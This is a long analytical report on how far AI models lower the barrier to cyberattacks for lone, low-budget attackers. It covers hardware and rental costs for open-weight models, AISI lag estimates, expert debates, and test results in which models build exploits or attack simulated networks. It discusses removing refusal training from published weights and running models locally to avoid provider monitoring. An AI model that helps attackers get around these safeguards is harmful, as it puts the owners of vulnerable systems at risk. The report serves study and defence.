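# AI-assisted cyberattacks by low-resource attackers: the computing power and skill they take

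## The attacker, the stages of an attack and the hardware models need

An AI-assisted cyberattack is an attempt to break into a computer system in which the attacker leaves part of the work to an AI model. The model might write a deceptive email or search a program for flaws. It might also work as an agent, using software tools over many steps to pursue a goal, and carry out much of the intrusion with little direction. Many people with little skill broke into computers long before they had AI to help, so the dispute is over how far AI has lowered the barrier to entry, meaning the skill, money, time and equipment an attacker needs to succeed.

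### Who counts as a low-resource attacker

A low-resource attacker is a person or small group without a large budget, a specialist team or state backing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers on a five-level scale by the people, time and money behind a single operation. RAND, a US research organisation, first published the scale in 2024.

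Low-resource attackers are those at the two lowest levels. The lowest level is one person with limited professional expertise in information security, who spends several days and at most $1,000 and starts with no infrastructure. The next level is one broadly capable person with several weeks, up to $10,000 and some existing infrastructure. These are upper limits, so the lowest level also includes complete beginners.

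On the same scale, an organised criminal group is about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million and major attack infrastructure. A state team has about a hundred people, a year and $10 million, plus advantages that are hard to buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. A leading state can commit a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion to its few top priorities.

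Budgets alone understate the gap between amateurs and states. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* points out that a state with tools and infrastructure already in place can launch one more attack for far less than it cost to build them. An amateur has to pay the full cost of every attack unless someone else has already built the tools and infrastructure.

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier describes how people can have the ability to carry out an attack without the skill. When seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, the claim was partly bravado, but what truth it had rested on their skill. The hackers derided as "script kiddies" had ability without skill, because they ran attack tools that they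 had not written and did not understand. A capable professional with $10,000 wants an AI model to speed up the work, while a beginner with the same budget wants it to supply the missing skill.

Low-resource attackers also tend to choose their victims differently. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a January 2024 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), rates the intent of state teams and organised crime groups as high, and that of novices with limited resources as opportunistic. An opportunist can look for one weak organisation among thousands instead of having to breach a particular one. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated several ways in as feasible even for attackers at the lowest level, including using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems and deceiving staff. These methods work mainly because the defender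 has made a mistake, and they require little of the attacker.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security analysts commonly divide an intrusion into seven stages, following a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) examined which stages cost the most when the attacker has no AI. They asked ten offensive-security experts at Google to analyse thirteen major attacks since 2010 and estimate how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage. They priced that time at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of the total.

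| Stage | The attacker… | Average share of cost | Bottleneck in how many of 13 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | picks a target and studies its people and systems. | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization | prepares the malicious program or file. | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | gets it to the target, by email for instance. | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | uses a flaw to gain a foothold. | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | plants software that keeps the way in open. | 3% | 2 |
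| Command and control | directs the planted software from outside. | 6% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | takes the prize, for instance by locking up data and demanding payment. | 18% | 5 |

Preparing an attack takes far more work than breaking in. Weaponization cost an average of about $207,000, or roughly five months of an expert's time at that salary, while exploitation took about two weeks. The last stage has the highest average cost, $525,000, but most of that comes from SolarWinds, the 2020 espionage campaign that reached its victims through a software supplier. Without SolarWinds, the average is $16,500.

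These estimates come from a small panel and cover thirteen highly damaging attacks, such as Stuxnet, the sabotage program discovered in 2010, and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. They don't show what an ordinary break-in requires, and their ranking is more reliable than the amounts. Still, five months of expert preparation is well beyond RAND's lone professional, who has several weeks for the whole operation, and the amateur could not do it at all.

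Sending a deceptive email or trying a leaked password has never needed much expertise. Rodriguez and colleagues name three parts of an attack that have traditionally needed an expert: finding unknown flaws, turning a flaw into a reliable attack, and the more elaborate kinds of deception. The NCSC's 2024 list overlaps with theirs and adds lateral movement, which is getting from the first compromised machine to others on the same network. NCSC analysts expected such work to keep relying on human expertise in the near term, so they thought AI would mostly help people who were already capable. Their forecast ran only to 2025.

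### Flaws, fixes and the time in between

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw to gain access or control. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work, which is part of why weaponization is so expensive.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, so even a careful organisation is exposed to it. Once the software's maker issues a fix, the flaw becomes what NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* calls a "known" or "n-day" vulnerability, and it endangers only systems that have not installed the update. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. During this gap, attackers can know about the flaw while many systems still have it.

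Zero-days have mostly been a tool of well-funded attackers. The 2024 RAND report supposes, as an illustration, that buying or developing one that lets an outsider run code through the Chrome browser would cost $500,000, fifty times the lone professional's entire budget. Google's threat researchers tracked 90 zero-days in 2025 and attributed nine to confirmed or likely financially motivated groups, matching the previous high, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026). Among state sponsors, groups linked to China used the most. Investigators cannot always tell who was behind an attack, so nine is a minimum for criminal use.

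All other attackers have relied on the patch gap, the period when a flaw is public but systems remain unpatched. Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate* reports that such flaws make up more than 80% of the security company Flashpoint's database of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. By Flashpoint's measure, the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 days in 2025. The NCSC put it at "days" in May 2025, without giving a figure. The two are presumably measuring different things, but both indicate that defenders have less time to install a fix. This does not necessarily help low-resource attackers, since somebody still has to produce the exploit in that time.

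### Open-weight and closed models

Whether AI can do any of this work for a poor or unskilled attacker depends partly on who controls the model. A model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Developers of closed models keep their weights private and let people use the models only through the developer's own service or an approved host. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models.

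A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training. AISI estimated that the cyber skills of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of frontier models, the most capable at a given date.

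### Why the size of a model decides the hardware

Anyone may download an open-weight model. Running it is another matter, and the obstacle is usually memory. The computer has to hold the parameters where its processor can reach them quickly, and the processor is generally a GPU, a graphics chip that happens to suit this kind of arithmetic and carries its own memory. To a first approximation:

memory for the weights ≈ number of parameters × bytes stored for each

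Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, but a model can usually work with less precise numbers. A common choice is 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. At 4 bits, a model with 20 billion parameters needs 20 billion × 0.5 bytes, which is 10 gigabytes (GB). A model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs 1.4 terabytes (TB), or 1,400 GB.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, released in August 2025, is close to the smaller size, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is the larger size.

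The research group Epoch AI has estimated the largest models that fit on two of NVIDIA's best gaming cards, the RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory and the RTX 5090 with 32 GB. Its calculation includes memory that the simple formula leaves out. Stored weights average about 0.54 bytes each, slightly more than half a byte. The model also needs roughly 7 GB of working memory to handle a text of 8,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write, about four for every three words), and overhead takes another 2 GB or so. A 20-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 20 GB in all, which fits on the 24 GB card. Epoch AI puts the limit at about 27 billion parameters for that card and 40 billion for the 32 GB one, which sold for under $2,500 in 2025.

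Longer tasks need more memory. Epoch AI estimates that at 20,000 tokens the working memory more than doubles, and the same 20-billion-parameter model would need around 29 GB, too much for the smaller card. This matters for intrusions because agents read and write a lot as they work, although some techniques reduce the memory needed.

Kimi K3 is far too large for a 24 GB card. The cloud company Hyperstack also calculates that it needs 1.4 TB before overhead. Another vendor, Yotta Labs (2026), says the actual download is 1.56 TB, which would fill 65 such cards. A user on Moonshot AI's page for the model says the smallest practical NVIDIA server has eight data-centre GPUs with 288 GB each, while Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more processors.

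Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so the machine has to keep all its parameters within quick reach rather than leave the unused ones on a disk. Even 104 billion parameters at 4 bits take up 52 GB, more than either card has. The storage format offers no easy saving, because Moonshot trained the model to run at 4 bits, as NVIDIA confirms in its description of the model. Owners of small machines can move part of a model into ordinary computer memory or compress it further, but Epoch AI notes that the first usually makes the model much slower and the second usually lowers its quality a lot.

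### Three ways to get computing power

None of this stops a person with a cheap laptop from using Kimi K3, since nobody has to own the machine that runs it.

Attackers who own their hardware have to buy it up front and are limited in the size of model they can run, but nobody else sees what they do with it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that running models locally limits how well anyone can monitor misuse. It adds that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which allows some oversight.

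Renting means paying by the hour for GPUs in someone else's data centre and loading a model onto them that the renter chooses. Thunder Compute, which rents out GPUs, advertised them from $0.35 an hour in August 2026. The renter still has to know how to set up the model, and the vendor has the renter's customer account on file.

With a hosted model, a company runs everything and charges for the text going in and out. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Thunder Compute. This route requires the least equipment and skill from the customer, and it is the only way to use most closed models. It also lets the company see requests and refuse them, though it may not do so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British institute and its US counterpart, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did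 not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, the model completed an attack on a simulated, undefended company network.

"Modest GPU hardware" and "few resources" are therefore different limits, and arguments about low-resource attackers go wrong when they confuse the two. RAND's amateur with $1,000 cannot buy the 32 GB gaming card, but could rent Thunder Compute's cheapest GPU around the clock for nearly four months, or pay for at least 66 million tokens (about 50 million words) from a model too large for any gaming card. A teenager who has no budget but already owns a good gaming computer can run a private model of up to 40 billion parameters. The hardware limit affects only people who want the model on their own machine, most obviously because they do not want a provider watching. At these prices, money is hardly a limit, at least for a single attempt. Skill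 is a third limit, and more memory helps with it only if the model that fits can do the parts the attacker cannot.

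## Four views of what AI has changed

Experts disagree about whether a model can do the parts of an attack that the attacker cannot, and about how much it matters if it can. Bruce Schneier and the cybersecurity agencies of five governments argue that AI puts attacks within reach of many more people. Researchers who study criminal markets reply that attacks were already within reach, and that criminals' real difficulties lie elsewhere. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Britain's AISI worry mainly about the strongest models, and want defenders to have time to use them before everyone else can. AISLE, a company that sells AI software for finding security flaws, thinks the expertise built into the software around a model matters more than the model.

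### Ability without skill

In his July essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier starts his argument from script kiddies, who relied on borrowed tools. As those tools improved and spread, the number of potential attackers grew. He expects AI to widen the gap between skill and ability much faster. An older attack tool does one job and its user has to know when to use it, but a model working as an agent can choose the next step, so its user needs to know even less. Schneier holds that most current models can already attack systems with minimal prompting, although skilled users get better results from all of them.

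Schneier also worries about who the new attackers will be. Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know where to put explosives, yet hardly any of them do it. He credits their years of training, which instil a moral code along with the knowledge. Someone who gets the ability from a machine hasn't had that training. A reader commenting on the essay suggested another explanation: impulsive people rarely finish long training, and teachers fail students who seem dangerous. Either way, the need for long training used to stop some would-be attackers, and AI models can remove that need. The comparison fits hacking less well, because many hackers learned in an underground that admired defiance of authority, so their training instilled less of a professional code.

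Schneier considers several ways developers could stop their models from helping attackers and rejects them all. Companies can train models to refuse, but people will share small open models that refuse nothing. Companies can report malicious requests to the authorities, but nobody monitors models on private computers, so he thinks reporting would help for "a few months at best". Developers can't remove the dangerous knowledge, because models need the same knowledge to find and fix flaws.

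He overstates the abilities of small open models when he writes that they are "just as good" as frontier models, especially when several work together. In AISI's tests, even the leading open models were months behind. But his argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a small model doesn't have to match the frontier if it is good enough for the attacks an amateur would try.

Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, makes a more modest case, that everyday hacking no longer requires a frontier model. He points to a careless hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models from late 2025, and says the man could now do as much with a model on his own machine. Uren cites no test of this. He also says that open models speed up experts and that attackers cannot simply ask one to run a whole campaign, which is a much weaker claim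 than Schneier's.

The argument has some official support. The heads of the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published on 22 June, that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and makes attacks faster and more complex. They expected frontier models to transform attack and defence within months. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, took the statement to mean that advanced hacking capabilities would reach the general public within the year, even if companies tried to withhold them.

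The agencies' wording is vaguer than that. They don't say which malicious actors they mean, and the term covers state teams as well as teenagers. They also give no evidence for the claim about barriers. Their advice, which they admit is not new, is to expose fewer systems, install updates sooner, deal with unsupported software, limit access and prepare for breaches. They presumably expect AI-assisted attackers to keep getting in by familiar routes, since the old advice would otherwise be of little use.

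The number of attackers matters because new flaws keep appearing, and the more people are trying, the more likely one of them is to attack during the patch gap. An anonymous reader of Schneier on Security thought the number didn't matter, since a defence that stops one script kiddie stops them all, which would be right if defences never changed.

### Attacks were already easy

Even if Schneier is right that AI gives people the ability to attack, that may not change much. A group of cybercrime researchers, mostly at Cambridge and Edinburgh, think AI has changed little so far, and they had most of their reasons before ChatGPT existed.

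In *A “sophisticated attack”?*, Collier and Clayton (2022) argue that unsophisticated attacks work because almost every system is insecure at some level. They quote a 2011 British government estimate that at least 80% of successful attacks exploited weaknesses that simple good practice would have avoided, and they see little evidence of overall improvement since. In 2015, teenagers stole customer data from the British internet provider TalkTalk using a method older than they were, though the company had described the criminals as very smart and their attacks as increasingly sophisticated.

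People with even less skill could pay for an attack. Since the 2000s, criminals have increasingly sold services instead of tools, which researchers call cybercrime-as-a-service. The seller runs the infrastructure, and the customer pays a small fee to have a website flooded with traffic until it fails, or to use machines that someone else has already infected. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, puts the remaining skill barrier at "near zero", which leaves little room for AI to lower it further.

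A cybercrime operation is a small business, and most of the work is running that business, which is why more people don't become cybercriminals. *Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, treats criminals as entrepreneurs who have to get started, overcome barriers to entry, find a way to grow and keep ahead of the defenders, until the market fills up. They can't raise outside money. Light Blue Touchpaper compares the result to a tech start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Somebody also has to answer customers, keep servers running and turn stolen data into money that the police can't trace. The work is dull, and the researchers think far more people leave because of burnout than because of arrest.

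Suppose a gang can break into 100 companies a month but has enough people to extort and collect from only ten. Its income would stay the same if an AI model doubled the break-ins to 200, but could rise tenfold if a model handled the negotiations, even with break-ins still at 100.

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) develop this distinction into two scenarios. In the larger one, agents automate most of the criminal business, and one person can buy software that does the work of a gang. In the smaller one, which they call "vibercrime", coding assistants help more beginners get started and experts work faster, but cybercrime is still organised in the same way. After studying criminal forums up to December 2025, they concluded that even the smaller scenario might overstate what had happened so far. They also doubt that laboratory results are a good guide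 to what criminals will do. Criminals already have cheap, familiar scripts that work well enough, so a new tool has to be better than those, and an attack that works for well-equipped researchers may never be worth the effort for an ordinary criminal.

The same researchers have a general reason to distrust alarming reports. Collier and Clayton point out that nearly everyone involved gains by calling an attack sophisticated. The attacker looks clever, the victim looks blameless, the police have an excuse for failing to catch anyone and the security company has something to sell. Calling an attack "AI-powered" could now bring the same benefits. The researchers have no product to sell, but they came to the AI question with a thesis they had defended for years.

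Their case is strongest for people who attack for money. Someone who wants to wreck a hospital's network or impress friends has no proceeds to cash out and no customers to support, so the limits on a criminal business hardly apply. Schneier's poisoners and bombers are in this second group. The forum evidence also predates the models that worry Anthropic and AISI most. Ben Collier's own summary for GAIL, the University of Edinburgh's generative AI laboratory, was "don't panic yet". He saw a nearer danger in companies adopting badly secured AI systems, which attackers could exploit with little effort or skill.

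### Time to prepare for the strongest models

Collier and Clayton describe systems that can be broken into with old methods. Many other systems are kept updated, so an intruder has to find a new way in. Anthropic argues that a shortage of experts has protected those systems until now.

All large programs contain flaws, some of them serious. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many go unnoticed for years because only a few skilled people can find and exploit them. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better at this work than all but the most skilled humans. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but almost never turned them into working exploits by itself, whereas Mythos Preview did so regularly. Anthropic expected other developers, including some who might not be careful, to build equally capable models before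 long.

Up to this point, Anthropic's argument is close to Schneier's. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning. (These engineers had a leading AI company's equipment and its best model, so their success is weak evidence of what a beginner with a gaming computer could do.) Anthropic disagrees with Schneier about which models can do this and whether a delay is worth having.

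The case for delay depends on whether attackers or defenders gain in the long run, and Carlini and colleagues think defenders will. When researchers first released fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks, people feared that attackers would benefit. Attackers did use them, but today fuzzers mostly help developers find and fix flaws. They argue that AI should go the same way, because developers can use a model to remove flaws before software ships. The danger is in the transition, when the world still runs old code full of flaws that a new model can find, and whoever searches that code first has the advantage.

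Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to a group of large technology companies, a bank and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. By October 2026 it had replaced this with a three-tier programme through which qualifying security professionals can apply for access to its most capable models.

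AISI, which has no product of its own to protect, makes the same case. It calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time", because defenders can use the best closed models before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Nobody can recall published weights, so defenders have only the time before release to prepare. AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, but warned that this estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps in capability, including the one with Mythos Preview. According to Aspen Digital's account of the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 still performed significantly below the newest frontier models in July 2026.

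A gap of that size protects users only if it is long enough for maintainers to write fixes and users to install them. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. By late May the count of serious flaws had passed ten thousand, and Anthropic said that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress.

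Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days, about four and a half months, between telling the maintainers about a flaw and publishing the details. If open models are only four months behind, one of them could find the same flaw before that period ends. If they are seven months behind, users would have ten or eleven weeks after the period ends to install the fix. The preparation time therefore helps somewhat, but not much for systems whose owners are slow to install fixes.

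Critics of the policy mostly accept that the capabilities will spread, and they object to it for that reason. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to plan for a world in which everyone has a model of that strength on their desk. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview, but argues that restriction diverts money and attention from better defences and concentrates power in a few companies. Yet Anthropic justifies the restriction as a way to get those defences built. The two sides disagree about what people do with the time gained by the restriction, which is wasted if they spend it arguing over access.

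Motive is also a concern, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is advertising it. Hughes and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI warnings in general. But some of the evidence in this case can be checked. Anthropic publicly described three of the flaws, one of them 27 years old, and the maintainers of all three programs have fixed them.

### The system around the model

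In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort accepts that results like Anthropic's are real but disputes that they depend on having Anthropic's model. Fort is founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which had been using a mixture of models to find flaws in widely used open-source software since mid-2025. He concludes that "the moat is the system, not the model". In business, a moat is whatever stops competitors from copying a company.

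Fort divides the work into separate jobs: searching a large body of code for the parts worth examining, spotting flaws in them, discarding false alarms and writing a correct fix. An attacker needs an exploit instead of a fix. In Fort's experience, no model is best at all of these jobs and larger models are not reliably better than smaller ones, so he calls the frontier "jagged". When AISLE gave small open models the relevant pieces of code, the models recovered much of the analysis behind the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

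Fort's second premise is economic. A buyer can make trade-offs among a model's intelligence, its price, its speed and the security expertise in the software that directs it. Fort compares models to detectives, and he would rather have many adequate ones search everywhere than one brilliant one who has to guess where to look.

Some arithmetic shows when that trade works. If one pass by a model has probability *p* of spotting a given flaw, and the passes are independent, then

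chance of finding it in *n* passes = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A cheap model with a 10% chance of finding a bug each time it reads the code would have a 90% chance of finding it within 22 readings. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview, while the smallest model that Fort tested cost $0.11 per million tokens. Reading the code 22 times with the smaller model would therefore cost about a tenth as much as reading it once with Mythos Preview.

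The 10% figure is invented, and the result depends on it. If the cheap model cannot detect a flaw at all, *p* is zero and more passes will not help. More passes also produce more false alarms. A model that wrongly flags sound code in 5% of passes has about a two-in-three chance of flagging it at least once in 22 passes. Someone has to sort the real flaws from the false alarms, and Fort says this is the step that requires expertise. Most of the small models he checked still reported one flaw after the maintainers had fixed it.

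Fort acknowledges that in his tests he gave the models the right code, sometimes with hints, and did not let them work as agents. He also accepts that building exploits may depend more on frontier models than finding flaws does. This matters little to his argument, which is about defence, because a defender can fix a flaw without exploiting it, but an attacker has to exploit it. AISLE's business also depends on customers believing that the system matters more than the model, just as Anthropic's depends on their wanting the model.

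Fort's argument almost implies that low-resource attackers still lack what they need, even if cheap models are capable enough. If the value lies in expertise that specialists have built into a system, an amateur who downloads a small model still lacks that expertise. That changes if someone packages the whole system and gives it away or sells it, which is how script kiddies got their tools.

### One attacker with one graphics card

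None of the people above made a forecast specifically about a lone attacker with little skill who runs a private model of up to about 40 billion parameters on one good gaming graphics card. But their arguments imply fairly definite forecasts.

| View | What the attacker can do | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| AI separates ability from skill (Schneier, the Five Eyes agencies) | Break into ordinary systems that the same person could not have entered before, because the model supplies the missing knowledge. | Beginners with such a model do no better than beginners with older tools, or get stuck wherever their own knowledge runs out. |
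| Attacks were already easy (Collier and Clayton, Hughes and colleagues) | Get in about as often as with rented or copied tools, then struggle as before to make money from it. | Criminals start trading AI attack tools and guides in quantity, or newcomers build lasting businesses without the usual helpers. |
| Only the strongest models change the threat (Anthropic, AISI) | Attack neglected systems, but not well-maintained ones until a much stronger model fits on the card. | Small models find and exploit new flaws in well-maintained software with little expert help. |
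| The system matters more than the model (Fort) | Find real flaws if experts have built the surrounding system, and very few with the model alone. | The same system, on the same budget, does far better with one frontier model than with many runs of cheap ones. |

If our attacker gets into a neglected server, Schneier can say that AI supplied the ability, and Collier and Clayton can say that anyone could have broken in. To choose between them, we need to know what the same person would have managed without the model. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a task with AI than without it. News reports of attacks almost never include this comparison.

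The case for preparation time could also fail for a reason unrelated to small models. Anthropic and AISI might be right about which models are dangerous, but the delay might still achieve little because maintainers and users don't install fixes fast enough. That would be a reason to doubt the policy but not their assessment of the models.

Privacy also delays this attacker. AISI's figure of four to seven months applies to the leading open models, and someone who won't rent the hardware to run one as large as Kimi K3 has to wait for a smaller model to catch up.

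### Which of these can be true together

More of these views are compatible than the tone of the debate suggests. Collier and Clayton agree with Schneier that software separates ability from skill. They wrote in 2022 that once people understand a weakness, they can automate the attack and put it in the hands of pretty much anyone. But they would dispute how much AI adds to automation that was already so far along. AI may make beginners more able while profitable crime barely grows, because technical ability was never what held it back.

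Anthropic and the cybercrime researchers are mostly looking at different targets, since the researchers study criminals who choose easy ones and Anthropic worries about software that used to be hard to attack. Organisations that install their updates could therefore face new danger while ordinary criminals carry on much as before. The two sides could also each be right about their own period, because the forum study ends in December 2025 and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

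Schneier imagines groups of small models working together, which is close to what Fort recommends, but Fort thinks experts have to design the arrangement. Both views could hold if experts design such a system and then release it, because the unskilled attackers Schneier describes could then use it. If the experts keep it to themselves, only they and their customers will have the ability.

Some of these claims contradict each other. Small open models cannot both match frontier models and trail them by months on the same tasks. Fort and Anthropic disagree about whether finding flaws in important software takes a restricted model. They are much closer on building exploits, where Fort concedes that Mythos Preview may be ahead. And if rented services had really cut the skill barrier to near zero, AI cannot be lowering it much further, unless it makes possible kinds of attack that nobody was renting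 out.

### Where the evidence could decide

Seven questions separate the four views, and most of them have at least some evidence behind them:

- What does it cost to run a capable model, and how long after the frontier does an open one appear? If the wait shrinks to weeks, there is no preparation time left to use.
- How do small models compare with the strongest when they have to find the flaw for themselves, and then exploit it? Fort needs them to come close on the finding. Anthropic needs a wide gap somewhere.
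- Do people without the skill get further with AI than without it? Schneier's argument depends on this more than on anything else.
- What did the attackers in documented cases bring with them? If they were mostly experienced, or had expert-built systems, then AI has been speeding up people who could already attack.
- How much could the same people do with older tools and easy weaknesses? The more they could do, the less there is for AI to add.
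- Do safeguards and limited release keep capable models away from attackers, and for how long? Schneier and Uren expect very little from them. Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise the least worried, found signs on the forums that safeguards do get in criminals' way.
- Has the overall number of attacks gone up? The cybercrime researchers would have trouble explaining a large rise that began with capable AI and had no other obvious cause. A flat line would be a problem for Schneier, though a smaller one, since he could answer that ability comes first and people take a while to use it.

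## What it costs to run a capable model, and how far open models lag

An attacker who wants a closed model's abilities without a provider watching has to wait for an open-weight model of the same strength. In its July 2026 study, AISI measured that wait and worked out what the models cost to run.

### How long the wait is

AISI tested the two open-weight models that looked strongest at hacking when they came out. Both are Chinese. One is DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and the other is Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. For each, AISI looked for a closed model with about the same results. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

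Part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. The institute sorted them by the experience a person would usually need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

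At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

Short tasks don't show whether a model can combine the skills they test, so AISI used "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attack or defence). It imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines in four separate sections, and the full attack has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

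On this range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even at release. V4-Pro must therefore lag by more than seven months on long attacks, so the headline figure of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2 rather than V4-Pro.

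AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the task results, because it has fewer ranges than tasks. A stall is also hard to interpret, because it looks the same whether the model doesn't know how to do the next step or has lost track of its plan after working for so long. AISI didn't tune its set-up to the open models, so their scores are probably slightly below what they can do.

The range is also easier to attack than a real company's network. The attacker starts with access to the network, the machines contain flaws that experts put there, and nobody is watching for intruders. These conditions help every model, so they shouldn't distort open models' lag much. But a model that reaches step 11 of The Last Ones might not get past step 3 on a monitored network.

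A lag in months also hides how much weaker the open model is. In February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated how long a hacking task frontier models could complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert would take. That length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the pace is steady, then

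task length an open model can handle ÷ task length at the frontier = 2^(−lag in months ÷ 4.7)

Open models would manage tasks 55% as long as the best closed models can if they lag by four months, and 36% as long if they lag by seven.

The pace has not been steady, because Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 jumped ahead of it in April 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into exploits. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%, though Mythos Preview was two months older.

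### The price of a run and the price of a success

At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The amateur on RAND's scale, with $1,000 to spend, could pay for 11 runs with an Opus model, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro. (The institute ran the open models through other hosts, so real costs may differ.)

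But these are prices for trying. GLM-5.2's $46 buys, on average, about a third of an attack. To find out what a completed one costs, we also need to know how often a run succeeds:

average price per success = price per run ÷ chance that a run succeeds

Suppose a model that costs $85 a run finishes three runs in ten. Each success then costs about $283. A model at $46 a run that finishes one in ten costs $460 per success, so it is more expensive despite its lower price per run. A model at $1.19 a run would cost less per success than either, at $238, if it finished just one run in 200. If it never finishes, 840 runs would cost about $1,000 and produce no successes. The very low price therefore saves money only if the model can do the whole job at least occasionally, and V4-Pro was the weaker of the two open models on the range.

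The success rates in that example are invented, and the formula assumes that the only loss from a failed run is the money spent on it. That is true on the range, which has no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, the first few failures might lead someone to fix the vulnerability before the attacker reaches the 200th attempt.

Attackers also can't always replace one long attempt with many short ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tried dividing a fixed budget of tokens among several attempts. This helped most on questions that a model can answer in isolation, and least on software and mathematics tasks in which an agent builds on its own earlier work. An intrusion is much more like those tasks, because every new attempt has to start from the beginning. Fort's case for many cheap passes is therefore stronger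 for searching code, where each pass is independent, than for getting through a network.

Spending more on a single attempt helps. According to the summary in agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. That rose to 10.5 hours when researchers gave it 10 million tokens for the tasks it had failed. So an attacker with little money gets less out of the same model. McFadyen and colleagues argue that evaluators should test with small budgets as well as large ones, partly because small budgets indicate what poorly funded attackers could do.

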